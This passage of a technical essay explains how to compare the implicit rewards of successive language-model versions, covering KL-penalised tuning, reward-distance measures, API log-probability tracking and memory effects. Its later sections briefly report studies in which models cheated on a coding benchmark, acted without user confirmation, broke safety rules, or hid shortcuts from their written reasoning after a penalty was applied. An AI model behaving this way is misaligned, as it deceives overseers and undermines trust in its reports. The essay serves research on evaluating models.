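| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | r | 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 2 | Tuning started from version 1 |

The products in each of the first two rows add up to 5.5 and those in the third to 2.75, and dividing by these sums gives the same probabilities in all three rows. The developers used the same reward as for version 1 in the first and third rows, but a different one in the second. Someone who has both versions but no record of how the developers made them cannot tell from the policy alone whether the objective changed.

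Doubling a reward changes what it predicts, so it is more than a change of units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, r implies that judges prefer C to B 67 per cent of the time, and 2r implies 80 per cent. New comparisons from the same judges could show which fits better, although their preferences may not be the ones that the developers trained on.

The same policy would have a different implicit reward under a different reference model. If the reference model had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.9, then A would have the highest implicit reward and C the lowest, even though version 2 gives C 73 per cent of the time. Using the wrong reference model doesn't affect the difference between the rewards of two versions that share it, but it can reverse the ranking implied by a single version's reward.

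### Chains of updates

The third row of the table is a chain of two updates, in which version 1 served as the reference model for version 2. For a chain that starts from π₀ and ends at πₙ, the log ratios of the steps add up to the log ratio of the whole:

log(πₙ/π₀) = log(π₁/π₀) + log(π₂/π₁) + … + log(πₙ/πₙ₋₁).

This holds however the developers trained each version, because the intermediate models cancel. If every step also reached the best policy for a reward rᵢ, with strength βᵢ and the previous version as the reference model, then up to a shift the total is

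r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + … + rₙ/βₙ.

Steps with a small β therefore count for more. Suppose the first step uses β = 0.1 and rewards refusing a certain request 1 point more than complying. This adds 10 to the log odds of refusing. The second step uses β = 0.05 and rewards complying half a point more than refusing. This subtracts 10, so the final model refuses exactly as often as the original. Adding the two rewards without dividing by β would wrongly suggest that the chain still favours refusal by half a point. Anyone who compared only the original and final models would see a log ratio of zero and miss two large changes of objective.

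The result of training depends on which model the penalty refers to at each step. If the developers in this example had kept π₀ as the reference model for the second step, the best policy would depend only on the second reward, and the first step would have no effect on it. The final model's log odds of refusing would be 10 lower than π₀'s and 20 lower than version 1's. An analyst who assumed that version 1 was the reference model would estimate the reward for complying at 1 point, twice its true value. The choice of reference model also matters when training is repeated with the same reward. A second round with r and β = 1 would leave version 1 of the three-answer example unchanged if π₀ were still the reference model, but would raise C's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 if version 1 were the reference model.

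### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Most developers publish only their final models, but Ai2 has also released the versions that led to them. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained with supervised tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Ai2 published a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage. Anyone can calculate the log ratio for each stage, but turning it into a reward takes different information each time.

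The supervised stage has no β and no comparisons, so its log ratio shows only which answers became more likely. For the preference stage, the developers used the supervised model as the reference and set β to 5, far above the usual values, because they divided each log ratio by the length of the answer. The implicit reward that fits their loss is thus

(5 / |y|) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where |y| is again the number of tokens. As with SimPO, length affects the result: the same rise in log-probability gives a 500-token answer only a fifth of the reward of a 100-token one. Two versions tuned in this way still need identical policies to have the same reward, because any positive shift would raise the probability of every answer, and any negative shift would lower it.

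The reinforcement learning stage also has a KL penalty, but the paper gives two values of β for the final 70-billion-parameter model, 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. One is presumably a misprint. An answer whose log-probability rose by 20 has an implicit reward of 1.4 or 14 depending on which value is right, and the released models can't be used to determine which.

Olmo 3 Think went through the same three kinds of training. Ai2 released the training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models, and *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO* is the model from the end of the preference stage. For each of the 200,000 prompts in that stage, the preferred answer came from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone judging the individual pairs. The implicit reward of this stage therefore reflects whatever distinguishes the larger model's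 answers from the smaller one's, which presumably includes sound reasoning but may include habits of style.

Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty for the last stage, so there is no β. But they published the explicit rewards, such as 1 or 0 for a mathematical answer and a score between 0 and 1 from another language model for open-ended chat. Because the training reward is known independently of the implicit one, these models are good for testing whether comparing implicit rewards works.

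Olmo 3.1 Think 32B was made by extending this stage. If the longer training only pushed the model further in the same direction, the log ratios of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, both measured against the model from the preference stage, should be proportional up to a shift. A mismatch would not prove that the objective changed, because the model may learn some parts of a reward sooner than others. Ai2 also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models trained from the same base model but separately on mathematics, code or instruction following, so their rewards certainly differed. A useful comparison method should find a smaller change of objective between Olmo 3 and 3.1 than among the RL-Zero models.

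Such a test needs to calculate both versions' log-probabilities with the same program. For speed, Ettinger and colleagues used one program to generate text and another to train Olmo 3. The two programs calculated slightly different log-probabilities from the same parameters, so the team added a correction to the training loss. Using one program for each version would show a difference even if the two models were identical. Random errors would mostly cancel, but an error of 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 10 over 10,000 tokens, as if the text had become about 22,000 times as likely.

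An update can also break the chain by changing the units in which a model reads and writes. In October 2026, Ai2 announced that *Nature* had published its technique for retrofitting language models to work on bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters, instead of tokens. A text has one spelling in bytes but can often be split into tokens in several ways ("learning" as one token, or as "learn" and "-ing"). The old model's probability for the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these splits, so the log ratio is no longer a simple sum over tokens.

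### Reference models that change during training

Some methods change the reference model within a single training run. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this with direct preference optimization. A hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy after a set number of steps. A soft update moves the reference model's parameters a fraction α of the way towards the policy's after every step.

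They wanted to prevent preference training from shifting probability to answers outside the data, as it did in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suspected that the loss makes this shift hard to reverse once it starts, and that a new reference model gives training a fresh start. Whether or not they are right about the cause, the results support changing the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers, a tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2 per cent after ordinary direct preference optimization, 27.3 per cent with soft updates and 27.7 per cent with hard updates.

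A hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the implicit reward of every answer becomes zero. The policy itself does not change, so two copies of the model saved just before and just after the update would behave identically. But if each copy were measured against its current reference model, only the earlier one would have an implicit reward that distinguishes between answers.

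Measuring both copies against the original model avoids this, but repeated updates then exaggerate the judges' preferences. After each hard update, training fits the same preference probabilities again, now relative to the new reference model. If training reached its optimum between updates, every round would add another r/β to the log ratio, and n rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by n. In the three-answer example, the reward measured against the original model would imply that judges prefer C to B 67 per cent of the time after one round, 80 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three, although the true rate stays at 67 per cent. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so the exaggeration depends on how many updates there were and how far training got between them.

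Soft updates don't divide training cleanly into rounds. At α = 0.6, one of the better settings in tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the original model's share of the reference model's parameters falls to about one part in 10,000 after ten steps. From then on, the reference model follows just behind the policy, and the implicit reward measured against it covers only the last few steps of training. Such a reference model is also hard to reconstruct afterwards, because it averages the parameters of many past policies, and averaging parameters is not the same as mixing probabilities. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried mixing parameters as a form of DeRa that needs less computation. It worked, but the resulting models performed worse. Developers who use soft updates would have to save the final reference model along with the policy for anyone to be able to calculate the reward that their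 loss was fitting when training ended.

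## Measuring how far apart two versions are

Two versions with the same reference model and β have the same implicit reward only if they give every answer the same probability, and almost every update changes some of those probabilities. Developers therefore need a distance that is small for a slight change in the reward and large for a serious one. Researchers in reinforcement learning faced the same problem with rewards for robots and games and proposed three solutions between 2021 and 2024.

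### Distances between reward functions

Two rewards with very different values can favour the same behaviour, so averaging the difference between them is not a good measure of how far apart they are. Doubling a robot's reward does not change which policy earns the most reward. Potential shaping doesn't change it either. It adds reward when the robot enters a promising state and subtracts it when the robot leaves. For a step from state s to state s′, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where the function Φ gives each state a number and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

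Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores both changes. They called it EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It begins with *canonicalisation*, which replaces each reward with a standard member of the set of rewards that differ from it only by shaping. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the standard member is

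R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average E is taken over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Adding shaping to R doesn't change the result, because the potentials it adds to the first term and to the average cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

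Suppose developers train the best policy for one reward when they should have used another. Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss, measured by the right reward, is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between the two rewards. The bound holds however the environment responds to actions, but the constant can be large. It grows with the size of the reward, and when the chosen set rarely includes steps that the policies often take.

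Because EPIC combines states and actions at random, it also evaluates rewards on impossible steps, such as a robot crossing a room in an instant. A learned reward can give almost any value on such steps because its training didn't cover them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance. Like EPIC, DARD ends with a correlation and treats the same rewards as equivalent, but its canonicalisation uses a model of the environment to choose next states that are likely to occur. The evidence for DARD is mainly experimental. In simulated physical tasks, it was better than EPIC at predicting how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform.

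*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of distances that use the environment's actual dynamics. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. This covers shaping and scaling, but also changes that average out. If a coin toss decides where an action leads, moving a point of reward from heads to tails makes no difference to any policy's expected reward. One way to canonicalise a reward is to fix some policy, write V(s) for the total reward that it expects from state s onwards, and use

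E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ now follows the environment's real probabilities. The result is how much better or worse action a is than what the fixed policy would do. STARC then scales each canonical reward to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the loss from using the wrong reward. If switching policies does not lower the total reward under one reward function, the loss under the other, as a fraction of the range of total rewards that policies can achieve, is at most a constant times the distance. For at least one such switch, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. A large STARC distance therefore means that optimising the wrong reward could cause a large loss under the right one. A large EPIC distance need not mean this, because the rewards may differ only on impossible steps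 or in ways that average out.

### One prompt, one step

Answering a prompt can count as a single step, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. Nothing follows the answer, so shaping can only add the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt. EPIC's canonicalisation then reduces to

r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)],

which subtracts the mean reward of the answers to prompt x. This removes any prompt-dependent shift, including β log Z(x), without anyone having to calculate it.

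Suppose version 1's implicit rewards for three answers are 0, 1 and 2, and version 2's are 0, 2 and 1. Both have a mean of 1, so the centred rewards are (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Multiplying them answer by answer and adding the products gives 1. The squares in each set add up to 2, so the correlation is 1/2 = 0.5, and the EPIC-style distance is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5.

The three answers also show how much reward can be lost when two versions are 0.5 apart. If the reference model gives the answers equal probabilities and β is 1, the best policy for version 1's reward averages 1.575 on that reward. The best policy for version 2's reward averages 1.155 on version 1's reward, a loss of 0.42. Without a penalty, the best policy for version 2's reward would always give the second answer, which gets 1 on version 1's reward instead of the maximum of 2.

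The loss of 0.42 is also the KL divergence of version 2 from version 1, because, as shown earlier, a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is β times its divergence from the best policy. Here both policies are equally far from the reference model, so the whole shortfall is lost reward. If two versions share a reference model and β, their KL divergence therefore already measures exactly how much worse the new version does on the penalised objective defined by the old version's implicit reward. An EPIC-style distance is useful mainly when β is unknown or when changes of scale should be ignored.

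A distance that ignores scale can miss changes in behaviour. In the earlier example where halving the penalty raised C's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, the EPIC-style distance between the versions is zero. In theory, it is also zero across the whole range of penalty strengths that turned a warning about credit card fraud into a partial answer. It therefore makes sense to report, alongside the distance, how much the spread of the centred log ratios grew. In the halved-penalty example, the spread doubled.

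With many prompts, one must also choose between a separate correlation for each prompt and a single one for all of them. Suppose two prompts have two answers each. Version 1's centred rewards are (1, −1) for both prompts, while version 2's are (1, −1) for one and (3, −3) for the other. Each prompt has a correlation of 1, so averaging the separate distances gives zero. Pooling the four answers gives a correlation of 0.89 and a distance of 0.23. Pooling seems better, since β is normally the same for all prompts, so a difference in β cannot explain why one preference tripled while another stayed the same. Separate correlations also need more than two answers per prompt, because with two they are always 1 or −1 unless a model scores both answers equally.

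A related method, from *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), compares models without using rewards. It describes each model by its log-probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The paper shows that if two models are close to the process that produced the answers, their KL divergence is about half the variance of their log ratio. In the three-answer example, with answers from the reference model, this formula gives 0.33 instead of the true 0.42. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, it would give 0.0033 instead of 0.0035. The formula is therefore more accurate for small updates than for large ones.

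Oyama and colleagues also split the average squared log ratio into the variation among answers to the same prompt and the square of each prompt's mean, averaged over prompts. Subtracting each prompt's mean leaves only the first part. This hardly changes the estimated divergence between models that are close together, but it can change the estimate for models further apart. Subtracting the mean requires at least two answers per prompt, and their main maps, which cover up to 552 public models, use 10,000 prompts with one answer each. They calculate that, for a fixed number of answers, the estimate of KL divergence is most precise when each answer has a new prompt. Comparing implicit rewards up to a shift instead requires several answers to each prompt.

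### Which prompts and answers

The distance between two rewards depends heavily on the answers used to measure it. When answers are weighted by how often they occur, the earlier rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) are 0.35 apart if the first answer makes up 80 per cent of the test set and the others 10 per cent each. The distance is 0.92 if the first makes up 2 per cent and the others 49 per cent each. The two rewards agree that the first answer is worst but disagree about the order of the other two, so the distance grows as those two make up more of the test set.

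A single absurd answer can have the same effect. Suppose version 1 gives two sensible answers rewards of 0 and 1, and version 2 gives them 1 and 0, so the distance between the versions is 1. If we add a page of gibberish to which both versions give −100, the distance falls to 0.009. EPIC has the same problem with impossible steps. The test should use only answers that at least one of the versions might plausibly write, so that agreement about gibberish doesn't hide disagreement about sensible answers.

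In measurements on public models, the source of the answers affected both the size and the direction of the change in log-probability from preference tuning. Oyama and colleagues calculated average log-probabilities for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 before and after its preference stage, with the lowest 2 per cent of values raised to a common floor. The average fell from −125.7 to −149.7 on answers from the model's own supervised training data, and from −85.0 to −117.0 on answers from Infinity-Instruct, another training set. Preference tuning made typical answers in both sets far less likely, so a comparison based on them would mostly cover text that the tuned model rarely writes. For SmolTulu, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Tülu data, the average rose by 108.4 on the Tülu answers and fell by 34.5 on the Infinity-Instruct answers.

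Broad differences between models are less sensitive to this choice. Oyama and colleagues used log-probabilities to predict the benchmark scores of held-out models. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.83 for Tülu answers, 0.82 for Infinity-Instruct and 0.77 for UltraChat. But these models came from many developers and varied widely in ability. Successive versions of one model are usually much more alike and may differ on only a few subjects.

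*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives an example of such uneven change. The experiment applied direct preference optimization to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, then measured how often the model gave a harmful answer a higher probability per token than a harmless one. The rate rose from 15 to 70 per cent on legal questions, from 13 to 43 per cent on financial questions, and from 47 to 79 per cent on questions about relationships. A test using only financial questions would therefore have found a change of 30 percentage points, compared with 55 on legal ones. The rates are calculated without a reference model, so they measure which answer is more likely rather than the implicit reward, but the uneven rise must still come from the tuning.

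How the answers are written can matter as much as the subject. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether Tülu 3's explicit reward model favours answers that depart from the user's task, and got conflicting results from two sets of answer pairs. One set used templates, which kept length, tone and fluency the same within each pair. The other used answers that models had written freely, and its unfaithful answers were fluent, well-structured corrections that the reward model scored highly for their quality. Templates isolate the feature of interest but produce cruder text than the model would normally write, so it seems sensible to measure a distance on both kinds of answers and investigate any disagreement.

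Using one model to write all the test answers biases the comparison. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that explicit reward models rank answers from the language model they were built on, or from its relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. Implicit rewards may have a similar bias. Test answers written only by the old version would also include few of the answers that the update made common. Drawing answers from both versions and at least one unrelated model would reduce the bias.

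A test set also becomes less useful if developers train on similar prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases similar to those in a test of misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Scores improved on that test but not on separate audits. Developers who compared implicit rewards on such a test would find a change on familiar prompts and might assume it applied more widely. They can guard against this by keeping some prompts secret from the people who design the training, provided those prompts also differ in kind from the ones used in training.

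### Answer length

The log ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to have log ratios further from zero. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes direct preference optimization overestimate the reward of a preferred answer when it is much longer than the rejected one, and underestimate it when it is shorter. Their method randomly picks as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains. They prefer this to averaging the log ratio over tokens, which they say smooths away the differences between tokens. Training with their method improved results by 5 to 12 per cent over ordinary direct preference optimization.

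Dividing by length can reverse a ranking, as with SimPO, so it may be wrong for measurement even when it helps in training. For a model trained with the usual loss, the implicit reward is the total, and an average would measure something else. For Tülu 3, whose loss divides by length, the average is correct. The comparison method therefore has to match the training method, and two versions trained with different losses may have no common measure that is right for both.

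Long answers also carry more weight in a correlation because their rewards vary more. One solution is to choose test answers of similar length for each prompt. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares divergences across settings by dividing them by the average length of the test texts, 972 bytes, and reporting them in bits per byte. Dividing everything by the same number makes results easier to interpret without changing the ranking of answers, but long answers still carry more weight.

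Part of the effect of length may come from the judges. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) study what happens when judges favour some feature of an answer regardless of its quality. They added signatures to answers and simulated judges who preferred certain kinds of names. Before tuning, the model was equally likely to use a favoured signature or another. After direct preference optimization, it used the favoured kind 96 per cent of the time, a difference in log ratio of about 3.2. An update could therefore change the implicit reward a lot just by teaching the model a habit like this.

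Ferrara and colleagues then let each judge have a separate bias in the preference model. They prove that the differences between the judges' biases can be estimated from the judgements, but the size of the bias they all share cannot. The same judgements could come from unbiased judges who rightly value longer answers or from judges who all overrate them. Correcting for length in human judgements removed about half of the extra length caused by direct preference optimization, with no loss of judged quality. The distance between two versions could therefore come mainly from one writing longer answers. Comparing answers that differ only in length, or only in a signature, would show how much of the distance that feature explains, but not whether the judges were right to value it.

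### Changed tokenisers

If an update changes the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, the two versions no longer predict the same units. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) describes what happens when Llama 3 has to continue the text "111+11=12". Its tokeniser treats "122" as a single token, so the token "12" is never followed by the token "2" in its training text, and the model never continues with "2". A version that worked with single characters could well add the "2". Comparing the two models' probabilities at that point would suggest that they differ on arithmetic, when they may not.

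*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that comparing the next steps of two such models requires translating their probabilities into common units. Bytes are one option. Phan and colleagues developed a way to translate directly between vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, a standard algorithm that repeatedly merges shorter tokens into longer ones. If the new vocabulary is the old one without the later merges, the translation is exact and requires only a fixed number of model runs per token. For unrelated vocabularies, an exact method exists but is slow, and they offer a faster approximation.

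Comparing the probabilities of whole answers is easier. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that different tokenisers divide a sentence's log-probability among different pieces without changing the total. This is strictly true only if the total includes every way of splitting the sentence, and in practice researchers use just the tokeniser's standard split. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that the resulting error is at most 0.5 per cent of the log-probability in most cases, though larger for texts with long, complex words. For an answer with a log-probability of −150, about the average for the tuned Tülu model above, 0.5 per cent is 0.75. An error of up to 0.75 is small compared with the drop of 24 in the average after preference tuning, but it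 could hide the effect of a minor update.

The error should be smaller still if each version and its reference model use the same tokeniser, because both probabilities in the log ratio then leave out the same ways of splitting the text, and much of the error cancels. The log ratio can be divided by the number of bytes to adjust for length. Dividing by the number of tokens would make the result depend on the tokeniser again, since a tokeniser with longer tokens produces fewer of them for the same text.

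### Models behind an interface

The comparison so far requires the probabilities of both versions, which developers have but outsiders often don't. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent requests to every model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23 per cent) returned log-probabilities, and these covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. Such a list usually can't be used to score a fixed answer, because the calculation fails if any of the answer's tokens is missing from the list. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that the company's reasoning models returned no log-probabilities.

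The published values also vary between identical requests, because the calculation depends on the hardware and on the other requests the system is processing at the same time. Chauvin and colleagues found that averaging ten responses was enough to handle this variation. They sent only the letter "x" and examined the probabilities of the first token of the reply, which let them detect changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights.

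These tests show that something changed but don't identify the cause, which could be new training, compression of the model or different hardware. Two companies replied to questions about suspected changes, but both declined to give details. In one alert, the tokens in the reply changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser. Detecting a change from a single token is much easier than measuring how far an implicit reward moved, which requires scores for many complete answers.

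An outsider who cannot see the models' probabilities can sample answers from each version and sort them into a few kinds. If the old version refuses a request 900 times in 1,000 and the new one 950 times, the log odds of refusing rose from 2.20 to 2.94. The increase of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.18, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Multiplying the increase by β gives the change in the implicit reward of refusing relative to complying, if all refusals are treated as one answer. The method cannot detect changes among refusals, such as a switch from polite ones to rude ones. It also reveals almost nothing about kinds of answers that appear in neither sample, including rare harmful ones.

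### Memory and context

A system's behaviour can change while the model's parameters stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists both further training and changes to the system prompt (the instructions a company places before each conversation) as ways a deployed model can change. Chauvin and colleagues mention three occasions in 2025 when the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An implicit reward calculated without the system prompt would have been identical before and after each change.

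Memory has a similar effect. Many agents now write notes about a user and read them in later sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do minor coding chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes about this, and were then given simulated high-stakes tasks with and without the notes. On tasks where the agent should have asked the user first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in less than 1 per cent of cases without the notes and about 80 per cent with them. This is a rise of about 6 or more in log odds. For tuning with β = 0.1 to have the same effect, the reward would have to favour acting without asking by at least 0.6.

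Notes from other harmless conversations made models too lenient or too critical. After users asked for kindness following a painful experience, models were more likely to overlook errors in later work. After users complained about uncritical feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, compared with about 1 per cent before. Liang and colleagues also found that models respond differently to notes formed in the same way. When models had written notes while legitimately repairing outdated software tests, Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark rose from 29 to 74 per cent, but Claude Fable 5's hardly changed. Two versions that agree closely on prompts without memory might therefore differ widely once they have memory.

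In the formula, a note is part of the prompt x. Developers can give both versions the same notes to isolate the effect of new parameters, or let each use the notes it wrote to measure the systems as users experience them. Changes observed in use can be hard to attribute. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory broke safety rules more often than an agent without memory that read the same emails. But the mix of emails also changed over time, so the researchers could not tell how much of the growth in violations was due to longer memory. They therefore tested copies of the memory from different stages on the same fixed prompts. Developers could test implicit rewards the same way.

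Oyama and colleagues' maps can also include changes of context. They calculated how the log-probabilities of 10,000 answers changed when they repeated the prompt, when they added "Let's think step by step", and when they did both. The combined change was close to the sum of the separate ones, with a median error of about 6 per cent. If this also held for notes and system prompts, developers could predict the effects of some combinations without testing each one. But notes and system prompts can give far more specific instructions, and may interact in ways that these two generic edits do not.

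### Reasoning before the answer

Models that reason before they answer pose the problem of summing over all possible lines of reasoning. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes this sum, the probability of the answer alone, as an average,

P(y | x) = E[π(y | x, z)],

where z is a line of reasoning that the model produces for prompt x. One can therefore estimate P(y | x) by letting the model reason many times, calculating the probability of the fixed answer y after each attempt, and averaging.

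The answer's probability has to be averaged over lines of reasoning before the logarithm is taken. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 under three lines of reasoning. The mean is 0.60, and its logarithm is −0.51. Averaging the three logarithms instead gives −2.37, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.09. The error is largest when different lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions, so an update that only made the reasoning more consistent could look like a change in reward.

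Sampling works well for short answers, such as the result of a calculation. With a long answer, nearly all attempts may give it a negligible probability, and the estimate then depends on the few that don't. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training a second model that sees the answer as a hint and proposes reasoning likely to lead to it. To correct for the hint, they weight each proposal by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the second one. The expected logarithm of the weighted average is never above the true log-probability, and approaches it as the number of proposals grows.

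The weights are unstable because small differences add up over thousands of tokens, as in the Olmo 3 example. Zhou and colleagues replace each ratio with the average ratio per token, which makes training steadier but introduces a bias. They accept the bias because they want to train better models. It is a more serious problem for comparing versions, because the bias may differ from one version to the next, and the calculated distance could reflect the estimation method more than the update.

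Scoring the reasoning and the answer together avoids the sum, but the distance then includes changes in how the model words its reasoning, which can be misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Comparing implicit rewards on the reasoning text could have made this look like a weaker preference for shortcuts, when much of the change was in whether the model wrote about them.

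## How well implicit rewards match the preferences they were trained on

Comparing implicit rewards is useful for checking an update only if each reward reflects the preferences its model was trained on. The standard test uses pairs of answers that judges compared but developers left out of training, and measures how often the reward is higher for the preferred answer. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. An explicit reward model is a good baseline because developers can train it from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss.

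### Accuracy on new answers

Several groups found implicit rewards less accurate than explicit reward models, especially on answers unlike those in training, as Razin, Lin and colleagues recount in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Some of the evidence came from RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert and colleagues that covers chat, reasoning and safety, and more came from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). Implicit rewards can do well on familiar data. The same paper lists twelve training runs with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, and accuracy on held-out pairs was between 78.1 and 80.5 per cent in all of them.

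Two implicit rewards can be similarly accurate and still rank many pairs differently. Two versions that each rank 80 per cent of pairs correctly could disagree on as many as 40 per cent, if they had no mistakes in common.

In the most careful comparison, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They did this once with UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, and once with RewardMATH, which contains right and wrong solutions to math problems. For some tests, GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

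| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New answers from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New answers from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
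| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The most striking result is in the fifth row, where the implicit rewards had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on solutions from another source. In the third row, however, implicit rewards trained on chat were ten percentage points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Nobody has explained this yet, so it would be wrong to call implicit rewards simply worse.

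Released models show a gap too. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether rewards can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each test has four answers to the same question in different styles, and a prompt that suits only one of them. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The explicit reward model of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored the suitable answer higher in 62.7 per cent of pairs, and the implicit reward of the model from its preference stage did so in 55.4 per cent. Out of all four answers, they ranked the suitable one first 39.3 and 31.1 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. If two versions of such a model differed on these prompts, much of the difference could be error.

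### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues show that a language model's implicit reward can recognise correct answers without the model learning to produce them. This contradicts a popular explanation of the gap, which holds that the model must learn to do both because giving an answer a high reward means making it more likely. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability grew, and a probability can grow by a large factor and still be tiny. They prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, the tuned model may still need about 5 × 10¹⁵ attempts.

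A model's implicit reward can recognize correct answers that the model fails to generate. One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward of a tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters told real cycles from false ones in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward. The same Pythia model did not generate a single correct cycle.

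Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular words of an answer. A network turns any text into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, which captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model calculates its score directly from the representation h of the prompt and the whole answer. Suppose that the representations stay fixed and that one training step uses the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The explicit reward of some other answer y then changes in proportion to

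h(y) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)),

where the dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products. A reworded version of y⁺ has a representation close to that of y⁺, so its reward tends to rise too.

The formula for the implicit reward instead sums contributions from every pair of tokens, one from y and one from a training answer. Each contribution's coefficient is positive if the tokens match but can be negative if they differ, so a reworded answer can lose reward when the original gains it. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, alternatives such as "Sure" may become less likely.

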